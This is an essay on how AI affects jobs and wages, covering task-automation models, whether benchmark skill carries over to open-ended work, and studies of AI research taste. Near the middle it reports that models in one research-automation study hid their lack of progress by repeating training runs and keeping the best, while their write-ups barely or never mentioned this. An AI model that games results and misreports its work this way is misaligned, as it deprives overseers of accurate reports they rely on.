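The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks software removed. Accounting clerks lost their simpler work and were left with discrepancies and problems that take training to solve. Fewer people could do the job, so pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the harder work of tracking and pricing and were left with counting, stocking and weighing. Many more people could do that, so employment rose and pay fell.

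The model behind this assumes that anyone in an occupation must do all of its remaining tasks, and that people with more expertise can do everything people with less can do, but not the reverse. People therefore qualify for a job if they can do its hardest remaining task. Suppose people's expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a job has three tasks that need expertise of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Only 20% of people can do the job. If a machine takes over the easiest task, the same 20% still qualify, and they spend more of their time on work that few others can do. If it takes over the hardest task instead, 50% qualify, and competition lowers the wage.

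Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because firms wanted only so much bookkeeping and needed fewer clerks as each became more productive. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that demand is elastic. The growth of online retail and its warehouses probably also explains some of the rise in inventory clerks. Two occupations can't settle which explanation is right, though Autor and Thompson report a similar pattern across 303 occupations.

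Grading affects the order in which AI automates tasks. In the main version of the model, machines automate tasks from least to most expert. AI trained on scores need not follow that order. It learned competition mathematics early, even though the subject takes a lot of expertise. The same graded task can also be expert work in one job and routine in another. Writing code that passes a set of tests is a junior programmer's core skill, but for a senior engineer it is one step in designing a system. An AI that writes working code therefore threatens the junior's wage and raises the senior's.

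In this model, an expert's pay rises while machines take over the tasks below her hardest one, then falls to the general level when they take over that one too. She still has a job, but only because Autor and Thompson assume that every occupation includes some generic tasks that no machine can do. If AI and robots did those as well, the model could not predict wages. Autor and Thompson take this possibility seriously. They are highly confident that in 2030 most adults will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less confident about 2040 and 2050.

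### Jobs that are hard to split

Firms can also change the mix of tasks in a job after automating some of them. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads scans and consults with physicians. If AI starts reading the scans, her pay depends on whether the hospital adds oversight of the AI to her job or hires a specialist for that and leaves her with the consultations.

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that AI's effect on a job depends on the cost of separating one task from the rest. If the cost is low (a weak bundle), AI takes over the task and the person's role narrows. If the cost is high (a strong bundle), AI helps the person but doesn't replace her, and she keeps a larger share of what customers pay.

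Luis Garicano's *The task is not the job* uses travel agents and accountants to illustrate why the mix of tasks in a job matters. Booking a flight was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and employment in the trade has fallen more than 60% from its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed moved into planned and luxury travel, and their average earnings rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. Accountants interpret tax law for a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on. A well-known 2013 study gave their occupation a 94% chance of automation, but America now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and government forecasters expect 5% more by 2034.

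Garicano gives several reasons why the tasks in a job stay together. Customers' needs may be unpredictable, so nobody can sort the easy cases from the hard ones in advance. Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. And when AI and a person produce something together, it is hard to tell whose work caused a failure, so clients want one person to be responsible for the whole result.

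Handovers between AI and a person can take more time than the automation saves. A customer-service call might take a person ten minutes, seven of them routine and three delicate. If the delicate part comes at the end, AI can handle the first seven minutes. The person then needs perhaps two minutes to catch up and three to finish, so the call takes five minutes of her time. If the conversation switches back and forth and she has to catch up four times, it takes eleven minutes, longer than handling the whole call herself. A manager at a Chinese customer-service firm gave one of Garicano's co-authors this reason for still keeping human agents after two years of using a specialised AI model.

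Garicano, Li and Wu develop the argument in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. They sort jobs into tiers. AI enters the tier of "clean, verifiable tasks" fastest, according to Markus' Academy's talk summary, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). This resembles the claim about grading, but Garicano expects such jobs to be only a few percent of the total. Most careers sit in a middle tier of bundled tasks. The top tier is jobs that rest on authority and relationships. For example, if an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day and the contract doesn't cover it, somebody must have the right to decide. Garicano sees this as a matter of institutions more than intelligence, because a manager can be held responsible for the decision in a way an AI can't.

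The classification gives a reasonable account of why some exposed occupations have held up, but it is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. For example, it is easy to call travel booking a weak bundle now that websites have taken it over. Garicano himself says that economists lack good research on which bundles will survive. Messiness alone also does not protect a job. According to Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano concedes that a receptionist deals with unpredictable visitors all day and may still lose out to a kiosk, because the work is not mentally difficult. Gans shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that a strong bundle can save a senior job while eliminating the junior one that used to do the automated task.

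Once AI can do the delicate part of the call, the cost of handovers becomes a reason to leave the person out rather than keep her, because the firm can then avoid switching between her and the AI. Splitting jobs is also getting cheaper. Since Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist, economists have explained why tasks are bundled together by the cost of coordinating separate people, and AI lowers that cost because it can brief a colleague in seconds. Some tasks will still need a person with legal authority as AI improves, at least until lawmakers create something like a licence for machines. But exercising that authority, like signing for an agent's work, may occupy few people.

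### Who works with the AI

The effect on a person's pay also depends on whether AI can carry out a project on its own or only give advice. Ide and Talamàs (2023) study this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, using a model in which everyone has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1. Each project involves a problem of random difficulty, which a person can solve if she knows enough. Someone at 0.5 finishes half of her projects alone. When she gets stuck, she can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", but each question takes some of the solver's time.

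Suppose answering a question takes half as long as a project. Four workers at 0.5 get stuck on half their projects, so their questions fully occupy one solver. If the solver is at 0.9, the team finishes 3.6 projects, compared with 2.9 if all five people worked alone. In this account, firms have hierarchies so that the people who know most can spend their time on the problems that nobody else can solve.

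Now suppose there are also AI agents with a knowledge of 0.5 that can run projects by themselves. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time but scarce compared with the number of possible projects, so renting an agent costs the 0.5 it could produce alone. The solver rents four, finishes 3.6 projects, pays 2.0 and keeps 1.6, compared with the 0.9 she would have made alone. The least knowledgeable people do worse, because they now compete with the agents and have lost the help of the best solvers.

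Advanced AI has a different effect. If agents are at 0.9, a person at 0.3 can run a project and ask an agent whenever she gets stuck. She finishes 0.9 projects on average, pays about 0.3 for computing, and keeps almost 0.6, twice what she could make alone. People at the very top still gain, but some former solvers go back to routine work.

If AI can only advise, perhaps because regulators forbid it to act alone, the least knowledgeable people gain the most. Computing power has no other use in the model, so advice costs next to nothing and the person at 0.3 keeps nearly 0.9. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is lower in this case, so limiting AI's autonomy increases equality at the expense of output. Companies' choices may matter as much as regulation, since a firm that can let an agent finish the project has little reason to stop at advice.

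Better AI erodes the expert's advantage. The solver at 0.9, who kept 1.6 when agents were at 0.5, would keep only 1.0 by leading agents at 0.8. Once agents reach 0.9, she can earn about what she would make alone. With agents at 0.99, she earns slightly more than that by asking them for help. Her income never collapses in the model because there are always more projects than the available computing power can handle.

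Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, removes that assumption. If there is more computing power than there are projects, renting an agent costs nothing, so agents would do for free any project a person might take on. AI that acts alone and knows more than almost everyone then leaves "no human contribution", while AI that can only advise leaves everyone earning roughly the same. The model's optimistic conclusion therefore depends on computing power running out before useful projects do.

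*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a gloomier account of the people who stay. In one simulation, AI becomes steadily more competent while people keep an advantage in coordinating teams. Good coordinators keep their jobs by moving from human teams to AI ones, people whose main strength was production leave employment, and wages fall for both groups.

### If machines can do everything better

The economist Daniel Susskind starts with a case these models handle poorly, in which machines do every useful task better than people. He thinks some paid work would remain even then, for economic reasons and because of people's tastes and moral beliefs.

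The economic reason is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or hold 20 client calls, while a person can write one report or hold one call. The machine gives up five reports for each call it holds, while the person gives up only one. If machine time is limited, it makes sense for machines to write and people to call. But if an hour of machine time costs $10, a machine can hold a call for 50 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for an hour's work. If machines are so useful elsewhere that the hour costs $1,000, a person could earn up to $50 for the same call. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people could find something to do, but not that they could live on the pay. Susskind makes the same point about wages and finds the formal research inconclusive.

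Some customers want a person to do the work even when a machine does it better. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still pay to watch humans play. Garicano summarises Imas's argument that cheaper goods leave people with more money for teaching, care, craft and live performance. He also reports experiments in which buyers paid a premium for something others couldn't have, and the premium fell by half when a machine had made it. But few clients care whether a person reconciled their accounts. Tastes can also change, especially if the machine's work gets much better, and Susskind suggests that people may come to prefer some things because a machine made them.

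Susskind distinguishes two reasons for the moral belief that a person ought to do certain work, such as sentencing a criminal. If people want a human judge because judges explain their decisions, a machine that gives better explanations removes the objection. If they think it is wrong for a machine to pass sentence however well it does so, the objection remains even as machines improve. This second objection is the only one of Susskind's limits on automation that doesn't weaken with better machines, but it probably applies to a small share of office work.

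Labour income can hold up even if only a small share of tasks needs people. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy close to full automation, where total labour income is roughly proportional to that share multiplied by how productive the rest of the economy makes the work. If the share halves every five years, labour income heads towards zero unless that productivity at least doubles over the same period. Nobody has measured either rate for AI, and how fast the share shrinks depends heavily on how quickly AI gets good at work that nobody can score.

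## Does skill on graded tasks carry over to open-ended work?

A person who moves from reconciling accounts to planning research may be safe from automation for a long time if AI has to learn each kind of work separately, but the move delays automation only a little if practice on graded tasks makes a model better at everything.

Most studies of this question call the harder work "open-ended", meaning that nobody can say at the start what a successful result will look like. Some open-ended work can still be graded. Finding a better way to train an AI model is open-ended because there are endless methods to try, but a program can measure afterwards whether a new method works.

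### What each side predicts

People who expect skill to carry over think scored practice teaches habits useful everywhere, such as splitting a job into steps, noticing a mistake and trying another approach. DeepSeek-R1 learned to recheck its own reasoning through scored practice. If they are right, scores for open-ended work should rise soon after scores on graded tests, even on tasks that no developer has trained for.

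Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the engineering version of this argument in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). He notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and that this is about the highest score the test's noise allows. Most people he meets at the leading AI companies now write all their code through AI, and a growing number also have it write the tests. He concludes that AI already automates a major part of AI research. Clark later told a reader he was very confident about further gains in engineering, but said there was little evidence that AI could produce the rare insights that change a whole field.

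Others expect models to do well mainly on tasks similar to those they have practised, so that the gap between graded and open-ended work widens while developers keep focusing on tasks that are easy to score. DeepSeek-R1 also fits this view, since its gains in mathematics hardly extended to software engineering. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* also expected AI to take over engineering more easily than coming up with ideas.

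Evidence that skill carries over is hard to interpret because a model's score on open-ended work can rise for two reasons. Its skill on graded tasks may have carried over, or the developer may have built a rubric or simulated workplace for that kind of work. AI companies publish little about what they train on, so outsiders usually can't tell which happened. Both are bad news for people who rely on ungraded work, but in the second case they are safe until someone decides that a grader for their job is worth building.

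### Code that passes its tests

Open-source software is a good place to look for the gap between skill on graded tasks and skill on open-ended work, because the same code is judged in two ways. Automated tests check it, and then a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, decides whether it is good enough to include.

In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to include as it stood. Typical faults were missing tests, poor formatting and code that was hard to work with. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), maintainers reviewed nearly 300 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those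 that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some human work. The changes came from models released between 2024 and late 2025, so the figure doesn't cover newer ones.

Scott Barnett's later study, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), followed code changes that people had accepted into popular open-source projects, 6,774 written by AI and 5,044 by humans in the same projects and period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI changes, so if 10% of human changes needed fixing, about 15% of AI changes would. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to AI changes, so most of the extra work didn't fall on people, though someone may still have had to notice the fault and ask for the repair.

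In software, passing tests still doesn't guarantee acceptable work, but by 2026 this gap seems to mean that AI's work needs repairs more often, rather than that AI can't do the work. Problems with the tests also caused part of the gap measured earlier. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped the best-known version of the benchmark because some tests were flawed and models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

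### Real work at a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch staff then graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of colleagues.

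*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average rubric score of 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. For example, when Astra ran a small pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it put in so much information that the chart was hard to read.

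The newer models in the November round did no better on the measure Epoch cares about most, whether a model meets the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects of a contractor. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

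A model can average 82% and still complete no task acceptably, because Epoch would send back a report that fails on one important point, much as it would a colleague's draft. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
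| 99% | 90% |

Real criteria aren't independent, but the pattern should roughly hold. The average score can rise for a long time while almost every piece of work still needs a person to fix it, and then many tasks become acceptable within a short period. Epoch has seen this happen once. In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. By October, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff had begun to use AI for that step in their daily work.

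Other tests of professional work give very different scores. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model won or tied just under half of the comparisons when the test appeared in September 2025, GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% that December, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. GDPval's tasks come with the files and instructions needed to do them. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 complete freelance projects from 23 fields. In its first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Nearly half of the failures were work below a professional standard, and 36% were incomplete or malformed files. GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of its GDPval comparisons, so the same model's results depended heavily on how much of the job somebody had already set out for it. Both scores are a year old and don't describe today's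 models.

The ranking of the models also changes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, although it rates the model poorly at software engineering. Epoch's staff had placed it 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and they criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Both choices are defensible, but a single score for "real work" depends heavily on who chooses the tasks and how.

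### Answering a research question

Research is the open-ended work that AI companies most want to automate, and two studies in 2026 tested AI agents on it directly. The first, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the answers online or in their training data. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results.

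The agents did all the engineering without help, but made little progress on the questions, and the research team rejected both papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, is based on more than a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or made-up data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and never changed course. Both finished hours early and had spent less than half of their budget for AI use, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it.

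Some of these failures look easier to train away than others. A program can check whether an agent used its budget or kept to the page limit, which the agents also ignored, so a developer could score those habits thousands of times. Knowing when to abandon an idea is about as hard to score as the analyst's choice of companies. The agents' own AI reviews raised many of the objections that human experts raised later, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. In this study, AI criticised the work reasonably well but mostly failed to act on the criticism, which fits poorly with the view that people will keep the checking while machines do the producing.

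The sample is two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. A reader of the essay pointed out that the results reflect both the model and the software around it, which decides when to plan, review and stop. Better software might fix some of the problems. The team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions.

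In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, a task that a program could grade. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its past mistakes.

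On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. It also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for this. The gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models hid their lack of progress by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Scores vary by chance from run to run. If the typical variation is one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points, even though the method hasn't improved. Fable 5 described its reruns as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, so the models saved less labour than their reports implied.

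Newer models whose training data probably described the human method did better, and GPT-6 Astra did best, but none matched the original. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty.

The models did badly on this task even though a program could grade the final result. Karpathy's conditions may explain why. A model can practise a maths problem millions of times, but a single attempt at this task took 3,000 chip-hours, or about $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, 5.3 million attempts, the number scored in DeepSeek's training run, would cost about $32 billion. Ten thousand attempts would cost $60 million, which a large AI company could afford, though nobody knows whether ten thousand would be enough. If this kind of research is hard for AI because practice is expensive, it will become easier as computing gets cheaper or as models learn more from each attempt.

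The value of automating only the engineering depends on how much of the job it is. If engineering takes a share p of the time and AI does it s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

a relationship known as Amdahl's law. If engineering is 70% of a project and AI does it 100 times faster, the project finishes only about 3.3 times sooner, because the remaining 30% takes as long as before. That is still a large gain for the people who do the remaining 30%, and Clark argues that even with no progress on research itself, firms would get faster and need less labour.

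### Being right every time

Delegating open-ended work also requires AI to be reliable, and a single score can hide how reliable it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, building them from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants. Problems with seeing images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how poorly it can perform.

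A drop from 97% to 86% is about what we would expect if five independent tries all had to succeed, since 0.97^5 is 0.86. By the same arithmetic, if the analyst's model of a company takes 20 steps and AI gets each one right 97% of the time, all 20 will be right only 54% of the time. At 99.5% a step, all 20 will be right 90% of the time. A program can catch a faulty step on a graded task and ask for another try, but on an open-ended task the error may survive into the final report, as Astra's missing answers did.

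Kelly and colleagues' questions have known answers, so a developer can train a model on the ones it missed. The exam shows that single-try scores overstate what people can rely on, but it doesn't show that models can't become reliable. In software, the agents in Barnett's study fixed most of their own mistakes afterward, which is another way to get a reliable result from an unreliable process.

### A growing chasm or a delay

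Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think this evidence reflects a lasting difference. Their November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, though they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. All three also worked on the study of the two unpublished papers. According to the essay on that study, progress is likely to be quick wherever results are easy to verify, such as in making AI systems run faster, but improving on verifiable tasks alone is unlikely to lead to broad automation of research.

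AI models can score highly on graded tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles. But no model produced a report that Epoch would have accepted from an employee.

Alternatively, open-ended ability may be rising too, some months behind skill on graded tasks. Although models did poorly in Owen and Bye's tests, Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and say that current models score far better than those of a year ago would have. Epoch's two rounds allow a rough comparison between its own work tasks and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mantell and Stewart give the October index scores, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's record score of 174, which GPT-6.2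 Astra roughly matches.

| Models | Benchmark index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, then 5.2 | 166, then 174 | 65%, then 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 169, then about 174 | 65%, then 65% |

Both models gained on the benchmarks, but the one in the first row also gained a lot on real work, while the one in the second row gained nothing there. Benchmark gains therefore don't automatically carry over to open-ended work, though open-ended ability can improve. With about a dozen tasks and one attempt at each, luck could explain part of the difference, and two rounds are little evidence of a trend. Still, whatever Anthropic changed between the two versions seems to have mattered more for Epoch's work than a general rise in benchmark scores.

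Games give a cleaner test of transfer because no one has prior experience with a new game. In six months the best models went from struggling to finish *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A sequel came out in 2026, so the models knew much less about it. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, according to Mantell and Stewart, while top human players win about 95%. Knowledge of the old game can't explain all of Astra's wins, so some skill carried over, though most office work, unlike a game, has no clear winner.

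A widening gap between graded and open-ended scores doesn't by itself show which reading is right. The gap would widen for a while even if both scores followed the same S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling, with open-ended scores running 12 months behind.

| Month | Graded score | Open-ended score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18% | 1% | 17 |
| 12 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
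| 18 | 82% | 18% | 64 |
| 24 | 95% | 50% | 45 |
| 30 | 99% | 82% | 17 |

The gap between graded and open-ended performance appears to widen for a year and a half, and then it closes. An observer in month 18 can't tell whether it will close, because a permanent gap would look the same up to that point. Models have also started to reach the ceilings of graded tests. Once Astra scores 98% on a test, further progress on graded tasks can barely widen the measured gap, even if models keep improving at mathematics faster than at anything else. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 show how much models can improve after they reach a benchmark's ceiling.

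The data so far suggest that skill on graded tasks carries over to open-ended work after a delay, rather than not at all, because scores on several kinds of professional work have risen within a year and Epoch has already handed one task over to AI. But nobody has measured the delay, and it probably varies a lot between tasks. It was short for making charts. In the 2026 studies of original research, AI did the engineering well but almost never succeeded on the main question, so any improvement there is still at an early stage.

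A better test would give many generations of models the same open-ended tasks and record which tasks developers had trained for. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, and Owen and Bye plan to expand theirs.

### Someone has to grade it first

The researchers in all of these studies had to grade open-ended work before they could draw conclusions about it. Epoch's staff wrote rubrics, the NeurIPS authors wrote reviews, and OpenAI's experts chose between two pieces of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

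Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns of "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Forecasters use trends in computing power or the length of coding tasks, because those numbers exist, and leave out the work of running five projects at once with no clear test of success. The report lists more than 60 tasks in AI research and rates each, on its authors' own judgement, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it alone). It breaks down the tasks that need "taste" especially finely, because people disagree most about those.

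Human grading is slow. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs of two AI-written papers. This keeps samples small, so chance and the graders' preferences affect the results. AI grading would be quicker but may introduce a different bias. In Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. Newer benchmarks of research judgement, such as TASTE and TasteVal, face the same problem when they compare a model's choices with experts'.

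The need for a grade also limits which tasks anyone can study. Epoch knows what it wants from a report, and researchers with an unpublished paper know what a good answer to their question would look like, so both can check the work when it is delivered. Nobody can check the analyst's research budget that way, so a study of this kind could not include it. The measured tasks are therefore the open-ended ones closest to being graded. Rising scores on them may be weak evidence of progress on decisions like the budget, where the delay could be far longer and no test would record when it ended.

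## Are people better than AI at choosing problems and allocating resources?

To test Phil Chen's claim that people will keep an edge in choosing problems, researchers have to compare people and AI making the same choices. Several teams did this in 2026. People did better in some comparisons and AI did better in others, depending on what they had to choose and how the researchers scored the choices.

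AI researchers call this ability research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It includes choosing problems and, on a small scale, allocating resources, since every experiment uses computing time that could have gone to another.

### Agreeing with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart.

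The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Other researchers, who had scored the same proposals without talking to the person who set the answer, would have picked it an estimated 77% of the time. With 92 questions, guessing could explain every model's score except Fable 5's, which was only just too high. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, and they scored at or near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

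Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough time and information to judge the proposals carefully.

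This is the best direct evidence for Phil Chen's side, but the 77% depends heavily on which pairs Baig and colleagues kept. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. When they compared proposals written for the same question, they felt strongly confident in fewer than a fifth of their choices. People therefore beat the models on the minority of choices that people found clear.

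Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. The last column gives what would probably settle each kind.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody misread the proposal, or both found it confusing | 23% | Reading it again |
| Researchers expected different experimental results | 23% | Running the experiments |
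| Researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently | 21% | Nothing factual |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Searching the literature |
| It was unclear whether the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading or gaps in knowledge, which a model could help with. Only about a fifth were clearly about values, the part of a decision that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call judgement.

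### How consistently people choose

Experts also disagree about finished papers, even when they have much more time, so short, unfamiliar proposals may not fully explain the 53%. In 2014, the organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 26% of them. Each committee accepted a little over a fifth of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

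NeurIPS repeated the exercise in 2021 with 882 papers, and *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer et al., 2021) reports 23% disagreement. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviews.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers had no correlation with the papers' later citations (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). For rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, the scores did predict citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting the best ones. Phil Chen's argument depends on people being good at spotting the best projects, because finding the few excellent ones matters more when an agent can carry out any project.

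Inconsistent experts also limit what a test of agreement can show. As with GDPval's judges, 77% agreement implies that each researcher is right only about 87% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. A perfect judge would then score only about 87% on the 92 pairs, because the answer key would be wrong on the rest. Since any disagreement with the expert is marked as a mistake, a model with better judgement than the researchers could score lower than they do.

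### Getting results from experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem by measuring results. They wrote eight tasks typical of AI development, such as choosing training data or training a model to predict human preferences. The model they were testing decided which experiments to run, and a second AI, the same in every test, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one AI chip.

They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then worked with the same coding AI under the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. A model that reached an expert's score with half the computing time got a multiplier of 2.

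Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3, roughly equivalent to reaching in 17 hours a result that took the best expert 40. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the human level. The best models' multiplier, which reflects how quickly they find a good answer, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled only about every 15 months.

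An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary. Saving chip time saves very little money at this scale, since 40 hours cost only about $100. Skill at saving chip time becomes valuable when each experiment costs millions of dollars, but nobody has tested whether the 2.3 figure holds at that scale.

Models still had weaknesses. The best human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a mistake consistent with Epoch's tests, in which Hong found that no model met the employee standard. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the human submissions combined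 known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified one. If people have an advantage in invention, 40 hours of computing was not enough to show it.

The result most relevant to ungraded work comes from a smaller experiment, in which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks and the model had to judge its own progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had seen their scores, so the comparison is unfair to the model, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. Still, the drop is consistent with much of the model's advantage coming from having something to measure. Without the score, the model nearly always built its own test, often from public data that it guessed would be similar.

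Chen, Wen and Kirchner also scored choices by their results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattering the user. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, trying one training method after another. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea after working for an average of 6.4 hours.

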